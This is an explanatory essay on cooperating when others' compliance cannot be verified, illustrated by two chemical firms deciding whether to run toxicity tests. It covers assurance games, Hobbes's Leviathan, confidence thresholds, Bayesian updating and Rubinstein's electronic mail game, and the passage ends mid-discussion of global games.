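# Acting on a conditional reason to cooperate when others' compliance cannot be verified

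## What is the problem?

Someone has a conditional reason to cooperate when they have reason to follow a rule only if others follow it too. A country may have good reason to respect an arms limit that its neighbour respects and little reason to respect it alone, and the same goes for a fishing fleet under a quota. Such a reason is hard to act on when the actor cannot find out whether the others are complying. The modern form of this problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. When game theorists took it up, political philosophers, beginning with Thomas Hobbes, had already worked on it for three centuries.

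Suppose two chemical manufacturers compete for the same customers, and each believes that nobody in the trade should sell a new compound before a year of toxicity tests. The tests are expensive and, worse, slow, but each firm would run them if the other did. Neither can observe the other's testing, however. A firm can issue a reassuring statement whether or not it has tested anything, and by the time a skipped test is discovered, the firm that skipped it has taken the market. The testing rule is a *standard*, a rule of conduct that several rivals accept as the right one for all of them. A firm *complies* if it follows the standard and *defects* if it breaks it. The firms lack *verification*, meaning any way of finding out whether the other complies before it is too late to respond. They want verification because it would give them *assurance*, enough ground for confidence that the other will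 comply, but they might conceivably get assurance in some other way.

Three questions about a firm in this position are easy to confuse. The first is whether it has a reason to comply. Because the reason is conditional, this depends on what the rival is actually doing, and the firm may have the reason without knowing it. The second is whether complying is its best choice given what it knows. This depends on the firm's evidence, which can be misleading. If the rival is quietly running its tests while every sign suggests that it is cutting corners, the firm has the reason to comply but would still be sensible to skip its own tests. The third is whether the firm can act on the reason. A firm that tests only because its insurer insists is doing the right thing, but not because its rival complies.

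Pettit opens *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory* with a similar separation. He asks whether rational, wholly self-interested individuals would cooperate, whether there might be a reason they should even if they would not, and whether enforcement would then be justified. The last question matters a good deal for the two firms, because rivals who need enforcement to cooperate are in a different position from rivals who need only information.

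### Temptation and fear

A payoff table sets out the firms' choice in numbers. One side picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet shows what each gets, with the row player's payoff first. Four letters name one side's payoffs: R when both comply, T when it alone defects, P when both defect, and S when it alone complies. Game theorists usually suppose that the two sides choose at the same moment, but Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’*, points out that the game is the same if each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, as two firms with locked laboratories do.

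Suppose first that the firms care little about the standard, and that a firm gets a payoff of 6 if it skips the tests while its rival runs them.

| T = 6 | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **Firm defects** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm's *best reply* to a given choice by its rival is the row of the table that gives the firm the higher payoff. Defecting gives the firm 6 rather than 4 if the rival complies, and 0 rather than −2 if the rival defects. Because defecting is the best reply either way, it *dominates* complying. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The only equilibrium in this table is joint defection, which gives each firm 0, while joint compliance would give each 4.

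A game in which T > R > P > S is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The name comes from a story that Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, attributes to A. W. Tucker. Two prisoners are questioned separately. If both keep silent, they get a year each, and if both confess, they get five years each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years each instead of one. Taylor observes that even if they agreed beforehand to keep silent, neither would have an incentive to keep the agreement.

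Suppose the firms accept the standard and this changes only T. A firm that thinks the standard is right for everyone takes less satisfaction in winning the market from a rival that complied, so T falls from 6 to 3.

| T = 3 | Rival complies | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **Firm defects** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the rival complies, the firm's best reply is now to comply, which yields 4 rather than 3. If the rival defects, its best reply is still to defect, which yields 0 rather than −2, so neither choice is always best. Joint compliance and joint defection are both equilibria, and both firms prefer joint compliance. (In a third equilibrium, each firm chooses at random with fixed odds, but this gives neither a settled way to behave.) A game in which each side does best by complying if the other complies, and by defecting if the other defects, is called an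 *assurance game*.

Accepting the standard changes the firm's preference only when the rival complies, as the two tables show. The firm then no longer wants to exploit its rival. But if the rival defects, the firm still gets −2 for complying and 0 for defecting, so it still has reason to fear being exploited. A firm that expects its rival to skip the tests will therefore skip them too, however sincerely it believes in testing.

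This result depends on the acceptance being conditional. A firm might instead count breaking the rule as a loss of 3 whatever its rival does. Its T would fall to 3 as before, but its P would also fall, from 0 to −3, which is worse than the −2 it gets by complying alone. Complying would then be its dominant strategy, and it would not need to know anything about its rival. The problem arises for actors with a more common attitude, who think everyone should follow the rule but do not think they must follow it while others take advantage.

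Writers rank the outcomes in the assurance table differently. Taylor ranks joint defection above lone defection for the defector. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) uses the ranking used here, in which a defecting firm does better if its rival complies (a payoff of 3 rather than 0). The equilibria are the same under both rankings, but the one used here suits commercial rivals better because a firm that cuts corners generally gains when its competitor is slow.

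Joint defection is an equilibrium in both tables, so an outsider who watches two rivals defect cannot tell whether they do so from greed or from fear. Taylor describes how the whaling countries of the 1950s and 1960s knowingly took far more whales than the stocks could replace, while the International Whaling Commission, which had no enforcement powers, failed to restrain them. He presents this as a case where it is in each party's interest not to restrain itself. The record fits that reading, but it would fit equally well if several fleets had been willing to stop provided the others did, and had not believed the others would.

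### Is belief enough?

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). Rousseau supposes that early people hunting a deer saw that each of them had to stay at his post. But if a hare came within reach of one of them, he went after it "without scruple" and cared little that his companions lost their prey. In the modern version, which *Assuring Cooperation* follows, the deer escapes if even one hunter leaves, so each should stay only if he has adequate assurance that all the others will. Rousseau attributes the failure to a lack of foresight rather than distrust, since his hunters "hardly thought of the morrow". With foresight, they would face the modern problem, in which each knows that a share of the deer is worth more than a hare but might still leave because someone else might.

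The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished the isolation paradox from the assurance problem while discussing how much a society should save and invest for the future. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates both games for many players. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with any number of people, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, complying is the best reply if and only if all the others comply. Sen argued that the assurance problem is solved if each person believes the others will comply, since nobody who believes this has a motive to defect. In the isolation paradox, the same belief makes defecting more attractive if anything, so people also need enforcement.

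An isolation paradox is therefore worth turning into an assurance problem, and Hammond thinks a utilitarian should want to do so wherever possible. One way is to change what the players want, as accepting a standard does in the tables above. He recognizes that this is harder in a large group, because one person among millions has a negligible effect on the compliance rate, so valuing a high rate gives that person almost no motive to comply. Defecting may remain the dominant choice unless people place some special value on everyone complying, and that value is lost when even a few defect. Two firms do not have this problem because each is half the market.

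Taylor doubts that the assurance game is a problem. If a game has several equilibria and everyone strictly prefers one of them, he expects rational players to reach it. By his definition, a collective action problem exists only where rational choices can leave everyone worse off than they need to be, so the assurance game does not qualify. He reports that Jon Elster, another theorist of collective action, considers it a problem, though a less serious one than the prisoner's dilemma.

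Taylor's argument is sound for players who know which game they are in, but the two firms do not. Each knows its own T is 3, but it can observe neither its rival's laboratory nor its rival's attitude to the standard, and the rival's T might be 6. A rival with a T of 6 will defect whatever happens, and the best reply is to defect too. On these payoffs, a firm that puts the chance of facing such a rival above one in three should skip the tests, even if both firms in fact accept the standard and would have been glad to comply. The firm must be sure not only that its rival is sincere but also that the rival is sure of the firm's sincerity, because a sincere rival that doubts the firm will defect out of caution. Rawls makes this condition explicit in a footnote on the prisoners, where he says their problem would be solved if they not only both held the principles of justice but also had *shared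 knowledge* that they did.

Rawls took the distinction between isolation and assurance from Sen and used it to argue for the state. For Rawls, the isolation problem is to recognise a prisoner's dilemma and work out which binding agreement would be best for everyone. The assurance problem is to satisfy the parties that the others are carrying out the agreement. Sen thought it was enough for people to believe that others would comply, but Rawls asks what would give them that belief, and his answer is penalties. He argues that even if the same sense of justice motivated every citizen, they would normally need an enforced rule before they could reasonably count on one another.

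A fine shows how this would work. Suppose an inspector takes 3 from any firm that skips the tests. In the first table T drops from 6 to 3 and P from 0 to −3, so complying now gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. In the second table T drops from 3 to 0 and P again drops to −3, with the same result. The fine removes any temptation to defect. It also reassures a firm that would defect only out of fear, because each firm can see that the other no longer has a motive to defect. Hardly any firm need ever pay the fine. Rawls expects the sanctions in a just society to be mild and perhaps never used, and he thinks much of their effect comes from people's mere belief that the sovereign is effective.

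Rawls insists on penalties mainly because people in a large community cannot be expected to trust one another enough to make enforcement unnecessary. That is a weak reason in the case of two firms, or five, whose managers may have known one another for years. His other reason applies to groups of any size. People who would willingly do their share hold back when they suspect that others are not doing theirs, especially when it is dangerous to keep the rules alone. The table represents greater danger as a lower S. Rawls's example is disarmament, where there are few parties and one that disarms alone may not survive. He writes that even just people may remain in permanent hostility when they fear one another.

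Penalties work only if an inspector can see into the laboratories, which the rivals themselves cannot do, and if the rivals take the inspector seriously. *Assuring Cooperation* argues that relying on penalties therefore only moves the problem. A person has reason to fear an authority if enough others fear it, but would be foolish to be the only one to obey it, so whether to treat it as an authority is itself a choice in an assurance game. The paper holds that every practical remedy for a prisoner's dilemma leaves people in this position. That seems too strong for an established state, where even a lone doubter can see the courts and police at work. It is much more plausible for an authority that does not yet exist. Rivals in a state of nature, with no common power over them, would have to create such an authority before any of them had grounds to rely on it.

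## What did Hobbes say about duties that others may not be keeping?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines people with no common power over them and asks which rules they would have reason to follow. He concludes that each person should always want everyone to follow the rules, but has to follow them himself only when it is safe. Hobbes was defending absolute government, but his reasoning applies to any rivals who accept a standard and cannot count on one another to keep it.

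### How distrust leads to war

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. Because people are about equally able, they are about equally hopeful of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. This is *competition*, the first of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel. The second is *diffidence*, his word for distrust. Someone who plants and builds can expect others to come in force and take his crops, and perhaps his life. His most reasonable protection is to master as many people as he can before they master him, which Hobbes calls *anticipation*. The third is *glory*, the desire for other people's esteem, which leads men to fight over a word or a smile.

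Distrust matters most for the two chemical firms because it affects people who have no wish to fight. Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, while others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". The modest ones cannot survive for long by defence alone, so they have to attack too, which means a few aggressors are enough to make everyone dangerous.

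Even Hobbes's definition of war depends on assurance. He defines war as a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as there is "no assurance to the contrary", just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two neighbours who have never fought may be at war in this sense. Such a war still ruins them, because nobody farms or builds without some confidence of keeping the proceeds. Hobbes doubted that the whole world had ever lived like this, but he thought civil war came close, and he described kings as watching one another across their frontiers like gladiators.

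### Wanting the rule and following it

For Hobbes, a *law of nature* is a rule, discoverable by reasoning, that forbids people to do what would destroy their own lives. The first law is to seek peace as far as there is hope of obtaining it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. Where there is no government, each person has the liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Under the second law, he should be willing to give up this liberty "when others are so too", and keep only as much of it against them as he would let them keep against him. If the others will not give theirs up, he has no reason to give up his, because doing so would make him their prey.

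The second law therefore states a reason that is conditional on other people's willingness, which nobody can observe. A third law requires people to keep their agreements. Hobbes says that all such laws always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so even someone who is unsure of everyone else must want them to take effect. They do not always bind *in foro externo*, or in action. Someone who kept all his promises when and where nobody else did would ruin himself, and rules whose purpose is to preserve life cannot require that.

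In the same passage, Hobbes also says that a person who has sufficient security that others will keep the laws towards him, but does not keep them himself, is seeking war. The duty to act is therefore suspended only while that security is missing. A firm that skips its toxicity tests because it has no idea what its rival is doing can appeal to Hobbes, but it can no longer do so once it starts to receive reliable reports that the rival is testing.

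The duty in conscience still demands something of a person. Hobbes says that the laws are easy to keep because they require only endeavour, but the endeavour must be "unfeigned and constant". He also says that someone who does what the law requires still breaks a duty of conscience if he believes he is breaking the law. In Hobbes's view, fear of punishment does not make someone just, even if it stops him from doing wrong. The firm that tests only because its insurer insists would meet Hobbes's standard for action but not for conscience.

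Some of Hobbes's later laws suggest what honest endeavour might involve for a firm that has no security. They require people to give mediators safe conduct and to submit disputes to an arbitrator with no stake in the result. Hobbes mentions disputes over whether somebody did something, which is what the two firms would need an outsider to settle. A firm that professes the standard but opposes every proposal for an inspector is probably not endeavouring very hard. It might still have a defence, because these laws too bind in action only where following them is safe, and an inspector who leaked the firm's formulas could be as dangerous as a rival who cheated.

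### Who performs first?

A *covenant* is an agreement in which at least one side is trusted to do its part later. Hobbes holds that if neither side performs at once, and no common power can compel them to perform, the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion". Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. The first to perform "does but betray himself to his enemy", and Hobbes thinks nobody can give up the right to defend his own life.

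The two payoff tables show when this danger is real. Suppose one firm runs its tests first, where its rival can see them, and the rival then chooses. If the rival's T is 6, it will defect, because complying would get it only 4, and the first firm will be left with −2. A firm that foresees this will not go first. If the rival's T is 3, it will comply, because 4 is more than it would get by defecting. Going first is therefore safe only for a firm that knows its rival's T is 3.

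The second firm has seen the tests, so it knows the other side has performed, and this knowledge changes its duty. Moehler (2009) explains in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* that a person is always bound in conscience, but is bound to act only if he can be sure of the other side, as he can when the other side has already done its part. Hobbes applies this even to promises made under threat. He argues that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, since his captor has kept his side of the bargain by sparing him.

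Hobbes also says that fear can release the person due to perform first only if it comes from a new fact, or some other sign, that appears after the agreement, because a danger that did not stop him from promising should not stop him from performing. If two rival firms agreed to run the tests knowing that neither could see into the other's laboratory, neither could withdraw for that reason alone. A firm would need new evidence, such as the other's product reaching the market suspiciously early.

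This restriction is hard to reconcile with the claim that anyone who performs first betrays himself, since that danger already existed when he promised. Hobbes says that people without a common power are judges of their own fears, so perhaps he thought that one of them would always find a new reason to be afraid. The restriction would then release almost everyone who wanted to be released. On a stricter reading, a firm that makes such an agreement knowing the risk must comply until something new gives it reason to fear.

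### The Foole

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole argue against keeping covenants. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking one counts as injustice. But he asks whether injustice might still be reasonable when it benefits the offender, especially when he gains so much that he no longer has to fear anyone, as when a man seizes a kingdom.

Hobbes sets aside mutual promises with no security on either side, which he says are not covenants. He asks only about someone whose partner has already performed or will be compelled to by a common power. That person has nothing to fear from his partner. He is like the second firm in the sequence above when its T is 6, which has watched its rival run the tests and would like to take the market. Hobbes's reply is therefore directed at exploiters, and it does not condemn a firm that holds back because it expects its rival to cheat.

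Hobbes first replies that a choice is unreasonable if it foreseeably tends to the chooser's destruction, even if it happens to turn out well. He then argues that where there is no common power, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who breaks his covenants thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. He can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably stake his life on their continuing to do so. Hobbes answers the example of the stolen kingdom in the same way, arguing that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed and that, if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

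Many readers have found Hobbes's answer to the Foole unconvincing. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, takes the most compelling objection to be Gregory Kavka's, that breaking a covenant is reasonable if the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery small enough. Kinch Hoekstra defends Hobbes by arguing that he was mainly answering a Foole who announces his policy. But Robson says that announcing it would be strikingly imprudent, so the difficult case is the Foole who keeps quiet and means to go on cheating for years. Robson argues that such a person would still suffer from guilt and from an unbearably bleak view of how far he can trust anyone else.

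The objection is strongest when rivals cannot verify one another's conduct. Hobbes relies on allies to discover the cheating and expel the cheat. But a firm that can hide a skipped test from its rival can usually hide it from future partners too. If they find out only after the firm has taken the market, it may lose less from their refusal to deal with it than it has gained. Hobbes's argument against exploitation therefore depends on much the same information that the fearful firm lacks.

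Hobbes would not need to show that the Foole always loses by breaking covenants if the duty to keep them rested on something besides self-interest. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, argues that the duty does rest on something else. On his reading, people make covenants for purely selfish reasons, but a covenant can then oblige them to act against their own interest. S. A. Lloyd moves further from self-interest, reading Hobbes as holding that a person acts against reason when he does what he would judge someone else unjustified in doing.

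Lloyd's reading may require more of a firm that cannot check its rival's compliance than a duty merely to return the compliance it expects. That duty would require nothing of a firm that expects its rival to skip the tests. On Lloyd's reading, the firm must ask whether it would blame a rival that skipped them and was equally unable to check. If it would, it has to run its own. However, a firm that would excuse its rival can also excuse itself, and Worsnip acknowledges that the answer may depend on how much compliance people expect. At least on the exemption from acting, the text favours the self-preservation reading, since Hobbes's stated reason is that complying alone leads to ruin.

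### Which game did Hobbes describe?

David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), interpreted the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. This reading is attractive because each of Hobbes's people does what is reasonable, yet all of them end up in a war that none of them wants. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a player would attack even someone he knew to be peaceful. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, objects that Hobbes's people seem to attack only because they cannot be sure that others will be peaceful. The second law of nature supports this objection, because a person who is willing to lay down his liberty when others lay down theirs does not have the preferences of someone in a prisoner's dilemma.

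Kavka and Jean Hampton both proposed a repeated dilemma instead. Suppose the firms in the first table, where T is 6, expect to meet for five rounds on average and never know which round will be the last. Each firm either defects every time or starts by complying and then copies its rival's previous move. Two copiers earn 4 a round, or 20 in all. A constant defector who meets a copier earns 6 once and nothing afterwards, while the copier loses 2. Two constant defectors earn nothing. The best reply to a copier is now to copy, and the best reply to a constant defector is still to defect, so the repeated dilemma has become an assurance game over the two policies. This change depends on each firm seeing what the other did in the previous round. If neither can ever see this, copying is impossible and repetition does not help them.

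In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Zenzinger sets out Hampton's explanation of why Hobbes's people fight when cooperation would benefit them in the long run. Some people are too short-sighted to see the long-term benefit or to care about it. The prudent ones would cooperate with anyone who cooperated with them, but they cannot tell who is short-sighted, so they defect in self-defence. Zenzinger doubts that such people could set up a sovereign. The short-sighted are bad at bargaining over who should rule, so that task falls to the prudent. The better the prudent are at recognising one another, the more short-sighted people it takes to produce a war. At some point, that number would be so large that the prudent would be too few to control them.

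Moehler argues that the assurance game fits Hobbes best, and he gives it the same payoffs as the firms' second table. His argument relies on the difference between the second and third laws. The second requires people to be willing to give up their liberty if others are, so it describes someone who prefers joint compliance. The third requires them to keep their covenants, but they must act on this only when they can be sure of each other. Against Hampton, he argues that even people who look ahead, and who believe that others do too, will generally fail to cooperate because of the problem of assurance. Hampton's prudent people also defect out of fear, so the disagreement is over whether there must be some short-sighted people for them to fear.

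Eggers thinks no single game is enough. He separates Hobbes's modest people from those who enjoy conquest and, following Kavka, calls the two groups *moderates* and *dominators*. Two dominators face a prisoner's dilemma, and two moderates face an assurance game. A moderate and a dominator face an *assurance dilemma*, which in the firms example is a game between a firm whose T is 3 and a rival whose T is 6.

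| Moderate's T = 3, dominator's T = 6 | Dominator complies | Dominator defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate complies** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **Moderate defects** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The dominator defects regardless, so the moderate should too, and joint defection is the only equilibrium. Eggers adds that distrust must have some origin, and he traces it to fights over things that two people need to live but only one can have. Two starving people with food for one have no cooperative option, so none of the three games describes their position. He concludes that Hobbes's war starts from such contests, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. He seems right about Hobbes's order of explanation, but the point matters less for the two firms, which can both run the tests and stay in business.

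Eggers's argument is more doubtful when he expects two moderates to attack each other even though peace is best for both. He reasons that the worst outcome is death and that each will choose the option with the less bad worst case, a rule game theorists call *maximin*. In the firms' assurance game, complying can yield −2 and defecting can never yield less than 0, so a firm that followed this rule would defect however unlikely its rival was to cheat. But two passages in Hobbes suggest that likelihood matters. He says that "reasonable" suspicion makes a covenant void, and the bare possibility of betrayal is presumably not enough to make suspicion reasonable. He also answers the Foole by asking what a person can reasonably expect.

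Moehler reports that Peter Vanderschraaf objects to the assumption that players have common knowledge of the game. Vanderschraaf rejects the assurance dilemma in favour of a model in which people's readiness to attack varies and their behaviour can change over time, so distrust may spread. Hun Chung's *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) offers a Bayesian analysis, in which each player assigns probabilities to the kinds of opponent he might be facing. Both approaches suit the firms better than a fixed payoff table, since neither firm knows whether its rival's T is 3 or 6.

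### Must the sovereign change payoffs or only beliefs?

A sovereign's purpose depends on which game describes the firms' situation. A sovereign who could inspect every laboratory and publish the results in time for rivals to respond, but could not punish anyone, would achieve nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, published inspections might be all the firms need. In a mixed population, they would let the firms that accept the standard cooperate with one another and defend themselves against the rest, but the rest would go on defecting.

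Moehler calculates how the sovereign's power to punish affects a Foole who expects 6 from undetected cheating and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. If the chance of getting caught is 3/8, his expected payoff from cheating, T, falls from 6 to 5/8 × 6 − 3/8 × 2 = 3, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. The Foole then has the same payoffs as a firm that sincerely accepts the standard, although his conscience has not changed.

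However, this punishment falls only on someone who cheats a partner that complied. It leaves P at 0 and S at −2, so a firm that expects its rival to defect will still defect, and the sovereign still has to persuade each firm that the other will comply. Raising the chance of detection would lower T further but would not remove each firm's fear that the other will defect. The flat fine on every skipped test did remove it, because it took 3 from P as well as from T. A sovereign who wants to make compliance safe therefore has to punish defectors even when everyone is defecting, which is when punishment is hardest.

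Hobbes seems to have wanted government to change both people's payoffs and their beliefs about what others will do. He says in chapter 17 that the laws of nature run against people's natural passions, such as partiality, pride and revenge, and that "covenants without the sword are but words". Information alone would not remove those passions. But in chapter 14 he explains that a covenant becomes valid under government because a power constrains "those that would otherwise violate their faith", so the other party's fear is no longer reasonable. The threat changes the payoffs of people who would have cheated. People who were willing to comply but afraid to, once they know of the threat, can expect others to comply too.

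## How sure of its rivals must an actor be?

Hobbes says that a person must keep the laws of nature once he has sufficient security that others will keep them towards him, but he never says how much security is sufficient. If one of the two firms can estimate the probability that its rival will comply, it can use the payoff table to calculate how high that probability must be before complying becomes the better choice.

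### The confidence threshold

Let p be the probability that the rival complies. In the firms' assurance game, a firm that complies gets 4 if its rival also complies and −2 if it doesn't, an average of 6p − 2. A firm that defects gets 3 if its rival complies and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 3p. These averages are equal when p is two thirds, so a firm should comply if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, and defect if it is less sure. Moehler gives Hobbes's people the same payoffs and gets the same threshold.

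The same steps work for any assurance game. Complying rather than defecting gains the firm R − T if the rival complies and costs it P − S if the rival defects. Complying is the better choice when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), and solving for p gives the *confidence threshold*:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

For the firms, this is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 67%. The threshold rises with the loss from complying alone. If that loss were 9 instead of 2, perhaps because one late product would bankrupt the firm, it would have to be 90% sure. The threshold falls as cheating a compliant rival becomes less attractive. If T were 1, the firm would have to be only 40% sure. A firm whose T is 6 has no threshold, because it does better by defecting however sure it is.

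The formula does not include R − P, the gap between the payoffs from joint compliance and joint defection. Suppose a rival's tests improve the reputation of the whole trade, so that a firm whose rival complies gains an extra 10 whether or not it complies itself. R rises to 14 and T to 13, which makes joint compliance worth far more than joint defection, but the firm must still be two-thirds sure that its rival will comply. Rivals who agree that cooperation would be very valuable may therefore be no closer to cooperating.

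More rivals make the requirement stricter. Suppose the firm has five, and that it gets the payoffs for a complying rival only if all five comply. It must then be two-thirds sure that all five will. If their choices are independent, the probability that all five comply is the probability for one of them raised to the fifth power, so the firm must be about 92% sure that each will comply. If it is only 90% sure of each, the chance that all five comply is 59%, which is too low. But if the five always did the same thing, perhaps because they followed the same trade association, the firm would need to be only two-thirds sure of each, as with a single rival.

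### Imperfect evidence

A firm that cannot see into its rival's laboratory may still be able to buy the rival's product and run a quick check. Suppose the check passes 90% of products whose makers ran the full tests and 30% of products whose makers skipped them. If the firm starts out 50% sure that its rival complies, it should expect 50 of every 100 such rivals to comply and 50 to defect. The check would pass 45 of the compliers and 15 of the defectors, so 45 of the 60 that pass would be compliers. A pass therefore raises the firm's confidence to 75%, and the firm should comply. Statisticians call this revision *Bayesian updating*. The table gives the results for other starting points.

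| Confidence before the check | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56%: defect | 6%: defect |
| 50% | 75%: comply | 13%: defect |
| 90% | 96%: comply | 56%: defect |
| 95% | 98%: comply | 73%: comply |

The check can change the firm's choice only if the firm starts out between about 40% and 93% sure of its rival. A more suspicious firm will defect even after a pass, while a more trusting one will comply even after a fail. A firm that is only 10% sure would need either a much stricter check that passed no more than about 5% of violators, or three separate passes from the original check, which would raise it from 10% to 75%. But the three passes work only if the check's errors are independent, which they probably aren't if the rival has learned how to fool it.

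The firm can also calculate what information is worth before paying for it. At 50% confidence, it does better to defect, which yields 1.5 on average, than to comply, which yields 1. With perfect verification, it would comply when its rival complies and get 4, and defect when its rival defects and get 0, for an average of 2. Perfect verification is therefore worth 0.5. The imperfect check is worth only 0.15, because the firm would sometimes comply when its rival defects and sometimes defect when its rival complies. If the firm starts at 30% confidence, the imperfect check is worth nothing, because it would defect whatever the result.

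All these figures assume that the rival has already chosen, so the firm is estimating a fixed fact. But a rival that is still deciding has its own threshold, and it is also estimating how likely the firm is to comply.

### Fear of being feared

The economist Thomas Schelling described the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on, and each further suspicion is a reason to fire first. Baliga and Sjöström quote this passage in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) and note that Schelling's formal model relies on false alarms. Each side knows that a failed warning system might lead the other to attack,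 so each becomes more willing to attack.

A quick check that fails one complier in ten could have the same effect. If both firms use it and defect when the other fails, each has to allow for a one in ten chance that the other will defect because of a false alarm.

Reciprocal fear can also spread without faulty instruments. In a hypothetical trade, 15% of firms have a T of 6 and always defect. Another 20% accept the standard but would go bankrupt if they complied alone, so their threshold is 90%. The remaining 65% have the payoffs of the standing example and a threshold of two thirds. Every firm knows these proportions, but none can tell which kind of firm it is facing.

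At most 85% of firms can comply, because 15% never will. The fragile firms need to be 90% sure that a rival will comply, so they defect too. That leaves at most 65% that can comply, which is just too few for the ordinary firms, so they also defect. No firm complies, even though 85% would have been willing to comply with a rival that did. An ordinary firm that considered only the cheats would put the chance of compliance at 85% and run its tests. That would be a mistake, because the cheats also cause the fragile firms to defect.

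If there were no fragile firms, the chain would not start. With 15% cheats and 85% ordinary firms, an ordinary firm that expects the others of its kind to comply is 85% sure that its rival will comply, which is enough. Ordinary firms could still all defect, as in any assurance game, but nothing would force them to. In the first case, fear spreads because the risk of meeting a cheat leads fragile firms to defect, and the combined risk of meeting a cheat or a fragile firm then leads ordinary firms to defect.

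### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, constructed an example in which two players cannot stop the chain with any finite number of assurances that both understand the situation. He calls the example paradoxical, and it is easiest to follow when adapted to the two firms.

Suppose that, more likely than not, no reliable toxicity test exists for the new compound. If there isn't one, running tests wastes money, and each firm should defect whatever the other does. If there is one, the payoffs are those of the standing example. Only the first firm learns directly whether a test exists. If it does, the firms' computers automatically exchange messages. The first firm's computer notifies the second's, which confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each firm can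 see how many messages its own computer has sent.

If the second firm has heard nothing, there is almost certainly no test, so it defects. If the first firm has sent one message and received no reply, either its message or the reply went missing. Its message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. There is therefore a little over a 50% chance that the second firm has heard nothing and will defect. The first firm needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate, so it defects too.

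The second firm makes the same calculation when it has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back. The slightly more likely explanation is that its confirmation went missing, in which case the first firm is in the position just described and will defect. So the second firm defects too, and the same argument applies after any number of messages. Even after fifty, both firms defect, although each knows that the test exists, knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels. They lack *common knowledge*, which would require those levels to continue without end.

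The argument works only if the threshold is above one half. If the firms needed to be only 40% sure, a firm whose last message had gone unanswered would be a little under 50% sure and could still comply, so the chain would stop. The argument also depends on the long exchange of confirmations. If the first firm could send only one message and the second could not reply, the first would be 99% sure that its message had arrived and the second would know it had been sent, so both could comply. Extra confirmations do harm because each one gives its sender a new reason to worry if no reply comes.

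*Faulty Communication*, a later study of the game, is less reassuring because it extends Rubinstein's conclusion to more realistic timing and to more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the chain of messages with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages seldom fail. With the firms' payoffs, a firm that hears from the mediator can comply as long as no more than a third of messages go missing. An industry body that sends every member the same notice may therefore do more good than a long private correspondence between rivals.

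### Why one half matters

Taylor expected rational players to choose the equilibrium they all prefer. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a general theory of how players choose among equilibria, called such an equilibrium *payoff dominant*, but in 1988 they also proposed a second criterion, *risk dominance*. In a symmetrical game like the two firms', a choice is risk dominant if it is the best reply to a rival who is equally likely to comply or defect. Complying is therefore risk dominant if the threshold is below one half, and defecting is if the threshold is above it. Against such a rival, a firm in the standing example averages 1 by complying and 1.5 by defecting, so defecting is risk dominant even though joint compliance is payoff dominant.

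Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, offered a reason for a firm to give its rival even odds of cooperating. In a *global game*, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a slight private error. They showed that when two players have two choices each, step-by-step reasoning leaves each player only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero.

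*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) contains an example that converts easily to the firms' payoffs. Suppose the cost of testing is uncertain, and let x be how much lower it is than in the standing example. Complying then beats defecting by 1 + x if the rival complies, and by x − 2 if the rival defects. Whatever the rival does, complying is best if x is above 2, and defecting is best if x is below −1. Between those values, the firms are in an assurance game, as in the standing example, where x = 0. Each firm makes its own estimate of x, and the two estimates differ slightly.

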